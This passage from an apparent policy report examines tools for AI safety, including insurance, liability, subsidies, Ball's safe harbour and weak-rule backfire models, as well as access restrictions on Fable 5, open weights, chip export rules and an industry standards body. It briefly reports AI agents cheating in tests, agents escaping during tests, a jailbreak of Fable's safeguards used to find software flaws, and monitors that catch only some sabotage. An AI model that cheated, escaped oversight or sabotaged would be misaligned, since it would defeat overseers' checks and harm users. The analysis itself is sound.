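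Excluding AI from insurance does little to make models safer. An exclusion removes cover for anything "arising out of" generative AI, so a business whose agent cheats in 0.8% of test runs loses the same protection as one whose agent cheats in 63%. Businesses may use less AI or ask their suppliers to accept more of the risk, but the exclusion gives them no reason to choose the safer agent. Conditional cover is more promising. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan describe new clauses that restore cover for AI under specific, well-defined conditions. If a clause requires a safeguard that works, every customer that wants the cover has a reason to demand that safeguard.

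Developers themselves can't buy nearly enough insurance. Semafor reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, although sources disputed the figure. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case with authors. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the company's insurance did not cover the full amount. Kevin Kalinich, head of cyber risk at the broker Aon, told the Financial Times that insurers lacked the capacity to cover model providers. Asianet Newsable quotes him as saying that insurers could not afford a mistake that became a "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

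For example, suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will almost never have to pay more than $25 million. If all the businesses use the same model and one fault affects them all, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. Its average payout is the same, but it now has to keep $1 billion available.

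A developer that can't buy insurance may set aside its investors' money instead. This preserves its incentive to be careful, up to the amount it could lose, but no outside insurer inspects its work.

### Pools, government cover and bonds

Nuclear power is a precedent for insuring a few companies against very large accidents. Reddy explains that American operators had to buy as much private insurance as they could get, which led insurers to form a pool. The pool employed engineers to prevent losses. After a major accident anywhere in the industry, every operator would owe an extra premium. Operators therefore had reason to care about one another's mistakes, which is partly why they created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to oversee themselves.

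*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer owned jointly by the frontier AI developers. It would enforce standards, review incidents and pay for shared safety research. Dattani argues that courts are slow and that most lawsuits end in settlements drafted by lawyers, with no expert investigation of what went wrong. Dattani works in AI insurance and has an interest in such schemes, but the point about settlements is sound. A mutual insurer would probably learn more from an accident than a court would. But it would spread risk poorly if its few members trained their models in similar ways and the models therefore had the same faults.

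*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes adding federally backed reinsurance (insurance for insurers) to cover catastrophes. Developers would have to buy private liability insurance, and an industry pool would cover recurring smaller losses. The government can pay victims when nobody else can. But if it charged every developer the same amount, or nothing, it would remove the incentive to prevent the accidents that private insurers can't cover.

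Catastrophe bonds would bring in other investors, who earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster occurs. AI Frontiers argues that these bonds could push laboratories towards stricter safety standards. Investors would presumably demand more interest from careless developers if they could identify them.

The same difficulty affected cyber insurance. In *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) argues that cyber insurers learned to price risk but never built the means of verification they needed to control it. Allen proposes, among other remedies, a database of AI incidents at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It would help insurers estimate how often accidents happen, but they would still have to inspect each developer.

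### Paying for safety

A subsidy doesn't depend on an accident, a lawsuit or the developer's wealth. In the filter example, if victims never sued, any subsidy above $10 million would persuade the developer to install the filter, and society would avoid $30 million of harm.

A government that subsidizes safety measures has to know what its money is paying for. Developers already pay for measures that customers want, so subsidizing those mostly increases profits. Better training data may make a model both safer and more capable, and a developer could claim the whole cost as safety work. The money may also go to the wrong company in a supply chain. Tsoy found that subsidizing the upstream provider can let downstream firms do less safety work.

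Delays are particularly expensive to subsidize. The developer in the earlier example lost $170 million by delaying alone but gained $30 million when all its rivals delayed too. A government could pay it more than $170 million to wait, and its rivals would then use the time to catch up. A common rule would delay the whole industry for longer without any payment.

### Ball's exchange of oversight for legal protection

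Ball would replace liability for misuse with private oversight. A legislature would create a commission to license several private bodies, which would write technical standards for safety and security. A developer could choose to join one of these bodies and submit to a yearly audit. In return it would get a safe harbour, a rule that protects a firm from liability if it meets stated conditions. This one would cover tort claims, which are lawsuits over wrongful injury or damage, when somebody else misused the developer's models.

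The developer would lose the protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if its oversight body found that it had broken the standards. It would also remain liable for harm from its own use of its models, for example if an agent escaped during a test. Ball suggests that lawmakers could limit the protection to smaller incidents, such as those causing less than $500 million of property damage. For larger incidents, the developer might have no protection, or the law might presume that it had taken reasonable care unless the victims proved otherwise.

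Ball wants several certifying bodies so that they compete on cost and try different methods, including using AI to monitor AI. But developers might all choose the most lenient body. To prevent this, the commission would audit the bodies regularly and could revoke a negligent body's licence. Every developer that body had certified would then lose its protection, including those that had done nothing wrong. This "blunt instrument", as Ball calls it, is meant to make developers avoid a body with careless clients.

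Suppose a strict body costs a developer $30 million a year more than a lenient one, and losing protection would cost it $400 million by the time it could join another body. The developer should choose the strict body only if the lenient one has more than a 7.5% chance of losing its licence each year. If the developer could switch quickly and lose only $100 million, that chance would have to exceed 30%. Both thresholds are high, because a body loses its licence only if a client causes serious harm and the commission finds the body negligent and is willing to act.

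The commission might not be willing to revoke a body's licence if most of the industry had joined it. Revocation would expose all those companies to lawsuits at once, and they would lobby hard against it. The threat is therefore least credible when most developers have already joined one lenient body, which is the situation it is supposed to prevent. A smaller penalty, such as a fine on the body or a limit on its market share, might be more credible.

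To protect independence, Ball also suggests making staff sell their shares in AI companies, keeping people who recently worked in the industry off the boards, and limiting the proportion of staff they make up. These rules address personal conflicts of interest, but a body would still earn its income from the companies it judges. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes this objection to a similar scheme and adds that nobody in it loses money when a verifier is wrong. Car insurers do lose money when safety is misjudged, and they fund an institute that rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians. The article proposes creating the same financial incentive in AI by requiring developers to carry liability insurance. This would help with losses that insurers can afford, but they too would need a way to judge the risk of catastrophes that have never occurred.

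A weak standard could also be worse than having no scheme. Suppose victims recover 40% of their losses. Without a safe harbour, the developer in the filter example pays $20 million in damages if it leaves the filter out, but only $18 million in damages and filter costs if it installs one, so it does. If it joins a body whose standard doesn't mention the filter, it no longer pays for misuse, so it removes the filter and saves $10 million, while the harm rises from $20 million to $50 million. Amodei's November principles avoid this by keeping a company that follows the rules liable for harm caused by carelessness, but that gives companies less reason to join voluntarily.

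### How a weak rule can make a product less safe

A weak rule can backfire even without a safe harbour. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist that adapts it, for example for hospitals. The developer chooses how much to invest in safety and performance. The specialist then adds to both and sells the product, and the two companies share the revenue. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either company or both.

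In the simplest case each unit of safety brings in 1 of revenue, which the companies split equally. A company that adds *x* units pays *x*², so it gets

*x*/2 − *x*²

from its own contribution. This is largest when *x* is 0.25. Without any rule both companies therefore add 0.25, and the product has 0.5 units of safety. After its costs, each company earns 0.1875 from safety. (Performance works the same way and doesn't change in what follows.)

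Now suppose the regulator requires 0.4 units of safety in the finished product and makes only the specialist responsible. Although the product already exceeds this requirement, the rule lowers its safety from 0.5 to 0.4. The general developer can stop investing in safety, because the specialist has to supply all 0.4 units to sell anything. The developer then gets half the revenue, 0.2, without spending anything on safety, which is more than the 0.1875 it earned before. The specialist's earnings from safety fall to 0.04.

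Any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect, and a minimum below 0.375 changes nothing. A minimum above 0.5 does make the product safer, but the specialist pays for all of the improvement. Above 0.75, the specialist would leave the market unless the developer contributed more.

A rule on both companies can do much better. Suppose the general developer must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1. Each company then adds 0.5 units. Safety doubles, and each company earns 0.25 from it instead of 0.1875.

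They could not achieve this with an informal promise. Once the developer had added its 0.5 units, the specialist would earn 0.25 by keeping its promise but 0.3125 by adding only 0.25 units. The developer would foresee this and invest less from the start. The rule works as a commitment device, which lets each company invest knowing that the other must invest too.

Laufer and colleagues prove that if costs rise with the square of investment, and both companies would invest in safety and performance without a rule, at least one weak rule on the specialist will backfire. Letting the companies negotiate how they share the revenue doesn't prevent this. Rules on both companies can also backfire if they demand too little, but a rule on the general developer alone never does.

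In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares the problem to a law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but places no duty on their suppliers, who may then relax their own checks. Laufer adds that the model doesn't show whether liability, audits or taxes are the best way to hold both companies responsible.

The backfire doesn't occur in Tsoy's model, partly because the two models treat costs differently. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, the specialist adds 0.25 units of safety however much it receives, so without a rule, every unit from the general developer makes the product safer. Under the rule, the developer's safety only replaces work the specialist would otherwise have to do. Tsoy's downstream firms aim for a fixed total even without a rule, so the provider's safety already replaces theirs, and a minimum below that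 total gives the provider no new opportunity to do less.

Both companies benefit only if buyers pay for safety. If buyers pay nothing for it, then in the simplest case neither company invests in safety unless a rule requires it. Safety starts at zero, so a weak rule can't lower it, but all the safety a rule requires adds cost without adding revenue. Companies may welcome a rule that makes their product more reliable for buyers, but we should expect them to resist one that protects only other people.

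### The tools applied to two measures

Meta's isolation of each Muse user's agent mainly protects customers, while a filter against biological weapons mainly protects outsiders. The tools affect these two measures very differently:

| Tool | Isolation of users' agents | Filter against biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Adds to what reputation already does | Works for attacks that victims can trace and the developer can pay for |
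| Negligence | Same, if courts expect isolation | Same, if courts also expect a filter |
| Insurance | Can lower the premium for frequent, modest losses | Hard to price, and the worst losses exceed insurers' capacity |
| Ball's safe harbour | Leaves the developer liable for its own faults | Replaces liability, so the body's standard decides |
| Subsidy | Mostly pays for what the developer would do anyway | Can work even if no victim could ever sue |
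| Minimum rules for both layers | Can raise safety and profits together | Can raise safety, but at the companies' expense |

The market-based tools work best for isolation, the measure developers are most likely to adopt without them. For the filter, a direct requirement or a subsidy is more reliable, because neither depends on what happens after an attack that might kill thousands of people and bankrupt the developer.

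Almost all the tools also need a technical standard. Strict liability needs one least, since the court only has to establish who caused the harm and how large it was. The other tools need somebody to distinguish safe developers from unsafe ones. An insurer or a government paying for results could use a measurement alone, and charge or pay a developer differently if its filter stops 97% of dangerous requests instead of 90%. A negligence court or a private body that grants a safe harbour also needs a pass mark, because it has to decide whether 90% was good enough.

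## Do safety rules shut out smaller developers, restrict access or move investment?

A safety rule has three parts, each of which can do economic damage by itself. The pass mark sets how safe a model must be, such as how many dangerous requests its filter must stop. The scope sets which companies, users and places the rule covers, and the paperwork is the reports and audits required to prove compliance. A strict pass mark can make a model less useful, a badly drawn scope can exempt a company's closest rival, and paperwork takes up employees' time even if the company's models were already safe. Anyone who blames a safety rule for keeping out newcomers, cutting off users or driving away investment should say which part is responsible, because a government can often change the scope or the paperwork without making any model more dangerous.

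### Who the California and EU laws cover

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Frontier developers must publish a report on each new frontier model they release and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue, must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. Only these larger companies face the law's fines of up to $1 million per violation. Because each company writes its own framework, SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety, and its burden comes almost entirely from which companies it covers and the paperwork it requires.

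The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets more safety requirements and has no revenue threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's figure and the same as in Anthropic's draft bill. The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks, secure it against attacks and report serious incidents. Developers of less powerful general-purpose models mainly have to document them. The Act places separate duties on companies that build applications, such as customer service chatbots, as Fast Company Middle East points out.

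A software company with $2 billion in revenue that trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ calculations has to meet the European systemic-risk duties but none of the Californian ones. A start-up with no sales and $3 billion from investors that trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ calculations falls under both laws, but the Californian law exempts it from the framework requirement and the fines.

Few companies that cross either computing threshold are small by ordinary standards. Suppose a chip performs 400 trillion useful calculations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Training at the higher threshold, 10²⁶ calculations, takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $139 million. Paperwork costing $1 million would add less than 1% to that. At the European threshold of 10²⁵, training costs about $14 million, and the same paperwork would add about 7%, or 14% if the price of computing halves.

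Korinek and Vipra (2024) explain in *Concentrating Intelligence* that the costs of computing power, data and skilled staff favour large companies even without any safety rule. They still found fierce competition. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had overtaken OpenAI's original GPT-4, and xAI had a model in the top three within 17 months of its founding. Korinek and Vipra take this as a sign that the frontier is open to anyone "willing to spend the requisite amounts". Those amounts have grown in the two years since. At the frontier, the cost of training probably keeps out far more companies than either law's paperwork does. Effects of the paperwork are more likely to appear among developers just above the European threshold and among the many firms that build applications.

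### What compliance costs

The best-known estimates come from the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment. The Commission assumed that an average high-risk AI system, such as software that screens job applicants, would cost about €170,000. It expected the AI Act's requirements to add €6,000 to €7,000 and compliance checks to add another €3,000 to €7,500, for a total of 5% to 9% of the system's cost.

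This average obscures the large fixed cost of a quality management system, the internal procedures a company uses to make sure that every product meets the requirements. CEPS, a Brussels think tank that worked on the study behind the assessment, estimated that a company without such a system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. For a firm that sells a single AI system, the procedures would cost more than the product. A firm that sells 50 could spread a €193,000 setup cost across them, paying less than €4,000 for each. A maker of medical devices may already have such procedures and pay very little extra.

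These are forecasts from before the Act took its final form, and they don't cover general-purpose models. We lack good public figures for what frontier developers spend on compliance, and a company's own figure would be hard to interpret because it might include testing the company would have done anyway. If a developer spends $30 million a year on testing and would have spent $27 million without the law, the law costs it $3 million, but a developer that wants weaker rules has an incentive to quote the $30 million.

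### When strict expectations help a newcomer

Safety requirements can also make it easier to enter a market. *Safety vs. Performance*, by Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, considers an established company and a newcomer that each train a model for two partly conflicting goals, performance and safety. The established company has to meet a stricter safety requirement because a scandal would do more damage to its reputation. It gives up some performance to meet that requirement, so the newcomer can match its performance with less data. Tsoy notes that the paper is about barriers to entry and doesn't examine why established firms invest in safety.

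As a simplified example, suppose the established company has enough data to score 90 points on performance but gives up 10 of them for safety, leaving 80. A newcomer that gives up only 2 points can match that with enough data to score 82. If each extra point takes 20% more data, the newcomer can enter with less than a quarter of the established company's data.

Now suppose a law makes both companies meet the stricter limit. The newcomer also has to give up 10 points, so it needs as much data as its rival, more than four times what it needed before. The law covers both companies equally and the newcomer has filed no paperwork, so the barrier comes from the safety requirement itself. That requirement also makes the newcomer's model safer. A government could exempt newcomers, as SB 53 partly does, but it would be accepting less safety in exchange for more competition.

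The effect depends on customers and the press holding famous companies to a higher standard, and it isn't obvious that they do in AI. In Gray Swan's tests, one of the agents that cheated most often came from Google, which has as much reputation to lose as any company.

### How privacy law changed the market for web tools

The best evidence of measured effects on market concentration comes from another field, data privacy. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg followed more than 27,000 leading websites and the vendors that supplied them with tools for advertising, measuring audiences and similar tasks. In the week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018, the websites' use of these vendors for visitors from the EU fell by 15%. The websites were more likely to keep the largest vendors, including those owned by Google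 and Facebook, and concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%.

Economists usually measure concentration by adding up the squares of the firms' market shares. If four firms have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market, the sum is 0.30. If the smallest firm leaves and the others keep their relative sizes, the sum rises to about 0.36, an increase of 19%. The change the economists found was therefore about as large as the effect of losing a firm with a tenth of the market.

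By the end of 2018 both overall changes had disappeared, although the effect persisted among advertising vendors, which regulators watched most closely. A study that stopped in June would have made the law look much more harmful than one that continued until December.

The vendors lost business because their customers dropped them, and this could happen in AI too. A bank that has to answer to its regulator for every AI supplier may keep two large ones and drop six small ones, even if all eight are equally safe. A public list of suppliers that have passed a common test could help the small ones, because the bank would no longer have to examine each supplier itself. The comparison with frontier developers is much weaker, because the GDPR applied to nearly every company that handled personal data, while SB 53 and the systemic-risk duties apply to few.

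### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The clearest case of a government restricting access on safety grounds began on 12 June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released both three days earlier. They share an underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos has fewer and was only for trusted partners who defend computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered the company's own foreign employees, and the letter gave no details of the security concern. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

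The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards and used it to identify several software flaws. In one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models and found that several, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had a strong interest in this result, but researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, also judged Fable's safeguards to be extremely strong. Officials may still have known something they did not tell the company.

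The government lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June it approved access to Mythos for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On 30 June the Commerce Department wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either Mythos or Fable (*U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Cyber Security News, 2026), and Fable became available again the next day.

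Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a small AI system that checks requests, to block the technique that Amazon had found. It works in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. These extra blocks burdened users much less than the scope of the order did. Anthropic had earlier reported that safeguards sent fewer than 5% of Fable sessions to a weaker model. Even at 5%, a user would lose as many Fable sessions in 18 days without the model as in 360 days with the safeguards. In both cases, the user could still use the weaker model.

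Nationality is also a poor guide to danger. An American criminal could have used the technique as easily as a foreign one, while a hospital in Spain could no longer use Fable to find flaws in its own systems. The classifier also hinders foreign intelligence services, which may have been the government's main concern, and it does so without having to identify the user.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig concludes in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that AI developers and their customers need to consider whether to check users' nationality. Such checks would have allowed Anthropic to keep serving Americans. They would also make a similar order less disruptive for domestic users, and so perhaps easier for a government to issue. Small developers would find the checks harder to afford, since much of the cost of an identity system is fixed.

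Anthropic supports giving the government power to block releases under a procedure set by law, but it warned that the standard behind this order would halt almost all new frontier models if the government applied it to everyone. According to DW, OpenAI was also asked to offer its GPT-5.6 model only to vetted partners.

Developers also restrict access themselves. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had put safeguards on Fable 5 that limited what it would do for people developing frontier language models, without making these limits visible to users. After open-source researchers and AI safety experts objected sharply, the company apologised and agreed to show when the limits applied. Such limits may slow dangerous research, but they also burden the people most likely to build a competing model.

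### What an open-weight developer cannot do

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in mid-July, about two weeks after Fable returned. It released the model's weights, the trained parameters, for anyone to download on 27 July (Chang (2026), *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*). People have linked the order against Fable to this release as a warning that American restrictions help foreign rivals. The order is very unlikely to have caused the release, because a model of this size takes months to develop. Kimi K3 also arrived too late to win over customers while Fable was unavailable.

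The open model Kimi K3 shows how quickly a restriction on the best models can lose its purpose. The testing firm Vals AI ranked it second overall, behind only Fable 5, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026). British and American government testers found that its hacking skills were still well below those of the best models, so in July a restriction on those models could still keep some dangerous abilities out of reach, but it would no longer do so once an open model caught up.

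TechNode's *Moonshot AI to make Kimi K3 available for public download* (2026) notes that developers can modify Kimi K3 and host it independently. Many safety measures assume instead that the company that trained a model also runs it:

| Requirement | Developer that hosts its model | Developer that has released the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model before release | Can comply | Can comply |
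| Remove dangerous training data | Can comply | Can comply |
| Keep or scan users' prompts | Can comply | Only on its own service |
| Cut off a user who plans an attack | Can comply | Only on its own service |
| Block a newly found way around the safeguards | Can update every user's model | Can only offer a new version |
| Exclude foreign nationals | Needs identity checks | Cannot comply |
| Withdraw the model | Can comply | Cannot comply |

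A government can subsidize a small developer that can't afford an audit, but no subsidy would let Moonshot monitor a copy of Kimi K3 on somebody else's computer. A rule that requires developers to monitor every model above a certain level of danger therefore amounts to a ban on releasing the weights of such models. Raising the revenue threshold or simplifying the forms wouldn't change this, because the barrier is the safety requirement itself.

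Preventing developers from giving their models away would be an economic loss. Korinek and Vipra point out that one person's use of a model doesn't reduce what is available to others, so giving it away brings consumers the greatest possible benefit, and other companies and researchers can also build on it. They add that releasing highly capable models in this way may at some point become a safety risk.

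Governments could place the duty on someone who can meet it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even if each takes only half a byte, the model needs 1.4 terabytes of memory, or at least 18 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Most people who want to use it will have to go through a company that rents out computing power, and that company could monitor them or cut them off. This would not stop a state, or a criminal group with its own chips, and it will work less well as smaller models become as capable. An open-weight developer could also reduce the danger before release, as Moonshot did when it removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi's next version. That method would satisfy a standard that limits the remaining danger, but not one that prescribes monitoring.

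Open models can change how severe a flaw in a closed model appears. After the June order, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. One of the four criteria in Anthropic's proposal is how much more a jailbreak lets the user do than widely available tools already allow. The same flaw in Fable would score lower on this criterion after somebody released an equally capable open model.

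### What investors have reacted to

Investors in AI developers worry about safety commitments and government action as well as safety failures. Anthropic's prospectus warned that more customers might hold back after the company refused certain military uses. Bove wrote in July that the risk of another government shutdown could hinder Anthropic's share sale. The shares still began trading in November, and they rose when the company delayed its next training run. Investors may have paid less because of these risks, but we can't observe what they would have paid otherwise. A warning in a prospectus doesn't show how large a risk is either, because companies list every risk that shareholders might later sue over.

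Few studies examine how markets react to AI rules, and one of the best concerns companies that use AI. In spring 2023, Italy's data protection authority made ChatGPT unavailable in the country for about four weeks over a privacy dispute. In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu and colleagues found that the shares of Italian companies with more exposure to generative AI returned about 9% less than those of companies with less exposure. The ban came as a surprise, which makes it easier to separate its effect from that of other news. But it cut off access completely, and a rule that required better testing and left ChatGPT available would presumably have affected those companies much less.

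### The chip rule and Malaysia's data centres

The strongest recent signs that a government rule can affect AI investment come from a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It restricts who may use advanced AI chips and where, but doesn't require anyone to test or safeguard a model. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, wants to stop companies from evading limits on chip shipments by renting chips in other countries (BIS, 2026).

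Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers of advanced chips need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide significant computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of a chip's speed. An Nvidia H100, a widely used chip from 2022, counts for about 15,800 units, so it takes roughly 760 of them to reach the threshold. A data centre with 50,000 H100s would reach it by renting about 1.5% of them to Chinese companies. Data centres that already provide this much computing power to such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence.

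The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on. Customers with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports the transaction. If an American cloud company and a Malaysian one built identical data centres with identical security, only the Malaysian company would therefore need a licence. The exemption raises a rival's costs, as critics fear safety rules will, though here the cause is the rule's scope.

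Malaysia has a lot of investment at stake. It approved 95.8 billion ringgit ($22.8 billion) of investment in data centres and cloud services in the first half of 2026, nearly 44% of its total approved investment, according to Xinhua's *Data center projects in Malaysia likely affected by U.S. reshoring* (2026). AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister told operators to comply with the new rule.

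Investment was already slowing before the rule existed. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) gives a total of 123.5 billion ringgit for the first nine months of the year. If that total counts the same thing as the first-half figure, the third quarter brought only 27.7 billion, compared with an average of 47.9 billion per quarter in the first half. One quarter is weak evidence, though, because a few very large projects can dominate it.

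On 13 November, three days before the government filed the rule, bankers said that about half of all financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stopped (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). Lenders may have expected the rule, but they also had a chip-smuggling investigation to worry about. The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) adds that the industry already faced doubts about its financing and returns, and that projects relying on Chinese customers were especially exposed. Soon afterwards, the government prepared a warning to operators because the United States had acted against specific entities in Malaysia (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*).

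A separate American plan could have a similar effect. In November President Trump announced that he would restrict American companies from building data centres abroad. Kenanga Research estimates that this could affect about 10% of Malaysia's planned capacity, Xinhua reports. The plan's details are not final, and the estimate doesn't cover the chip rule. The two measures would affect different projects, because the plan targets American companies, which the chip rule exempts. The chip rule mainly threatens projects with Chinese customers.

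Researchers could use that difference to tell the causes apart. If projects with Chinese customers stall in 2027 and projects for American companies go ahead, the chip rule is the likely reason. If both stall, the plan to keep data centres in America or a general shortage of finance would explain it better. Comparing projects for Chinese customers inside and outside the five countries would help to show how much the special licences for those five matter. Researchers would also have to trace where the money went, because a data centre that Malaysia loses may be built in Texas, in China or not at all.

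## Can rival developers agree on safety standards without restricting competition?

The US government imposed the Fable 5 order and the chip rule on companies. Developers can also write safety standards themselves, and three of the largest have been trying to do so since the summer of 2026. They know the technology better than most officials and can move faster than Congress. But they are competitors, and an agreement between competitors about what they will sell, or when, may be illegal even if they all want to prevent a disaster.

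### From Hassabis's proposal to the White House Accord

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis proposed that the United States lead the creation of a standards body for frontier AI. He preferred a body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulator of American brokerage firms, to a new federal agency, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构* (2026). OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, The Straits Times reported. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies hoped to launch the body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight.

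Google, OpenAI and Anthropic originally wanted federal oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Li (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, attributes the failure to public opposition from Zuckerberg and Huang. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

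The authority would support outside testing of models before release and write rules for reporting incidents. It would spell out what the laboratories' earlier voluntary promises require in practice and decide who qualifies as an independent auditor. The working group has not settled whether the authority should test models itself. The government's testing centre, CAISI, already does some testing, but some members doubt that it has the resources for increasingly complex tests. The companies have not explained how the authority would enforce its rules.

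It is also unclear which developers would have to follow the standards. Li reports that the first round of assessments will probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models, although the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. The authority would define that threshold, so its founders would help decide which of their competitors had to comply. Some people in the industry fear that open-model developers will have little say in the standards. Keeping the authority independent will also be difficult. One candidate for science adviser, Paul Christiano, advises CAISI and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation.

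By early December the companies do not appear to have launched the authority.

Meanwhile, on 29 September, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of six companies: Nvidia, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that companies should establish for frontier models:

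- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from entering other systems in unintended ways.
- A separate internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

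The signers also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei described it as only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

The accord sets no minimum performance for its four layers. A developer whose monitor catches 60% of sabotage and one whose monitor catches 97% could both have all four in place. This makes the accord a weak safety standard, but it also means the signers gave up very little of what they compete on. The legal risk is greater in their regular meetings, where they could agree to more.

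### What competition law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Courts apply one of two standards, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. They treat plainly anticompetitive agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal per se, so companies cannot defend them by citing their benefits. They judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms.

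If three developers agree to charge at least $30 a month for a subscription, they break the law even if a cheaper rival makes the agreement useless. If they instead share the cost of a test laboratory, a court would consider its effect on prices, quality and choice.

An agreement between competitors can be unlawful even if it doesn't cover prices. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing and installing equipment that reduces exhaust pollution. The carmakers settled by accepting a court order against such agreements. If the accusation was true, they had slowed innovation together and harmed the public by prolonging air pollution. Amodei also wants rivals to slow innovation together, but to protect outsiders, so a judge has to be able to distinguish that kind of agreement from the one the carmakers allegedly made.

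The most difficult precedent for AI developers is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The Society's code of ethics barred engineers from competing on price, so a client had to choose an engineer before negotiating the fee. The Society argued that engineers who bid against one another would cut corners to win work, making buildings and bridges less safe.

The Supreme Court didn't try to find out whether this was true. It held that defendants may argue under the rule of reason that their agreement helps competition, but not that competition itself is harmful. Congress had chosen competition when it passed the Sherman Act, and the Court said making exceptions for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the statute. But it left room for a narrower rule against deceptively low bids.

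Like the Society, Amodei believes that rivals cut back on safety to win business and should therefore limit one form of competition, in his case speed. He may be right about the facts, as the engineers may have been, but a court that followed the 1978 decision would not accept those facts as a defence for a private agreement.

### The Buist lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* claim that the four companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and that this restricts output and quality (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). They seek triple damages and a court order to end the alleged agreement.

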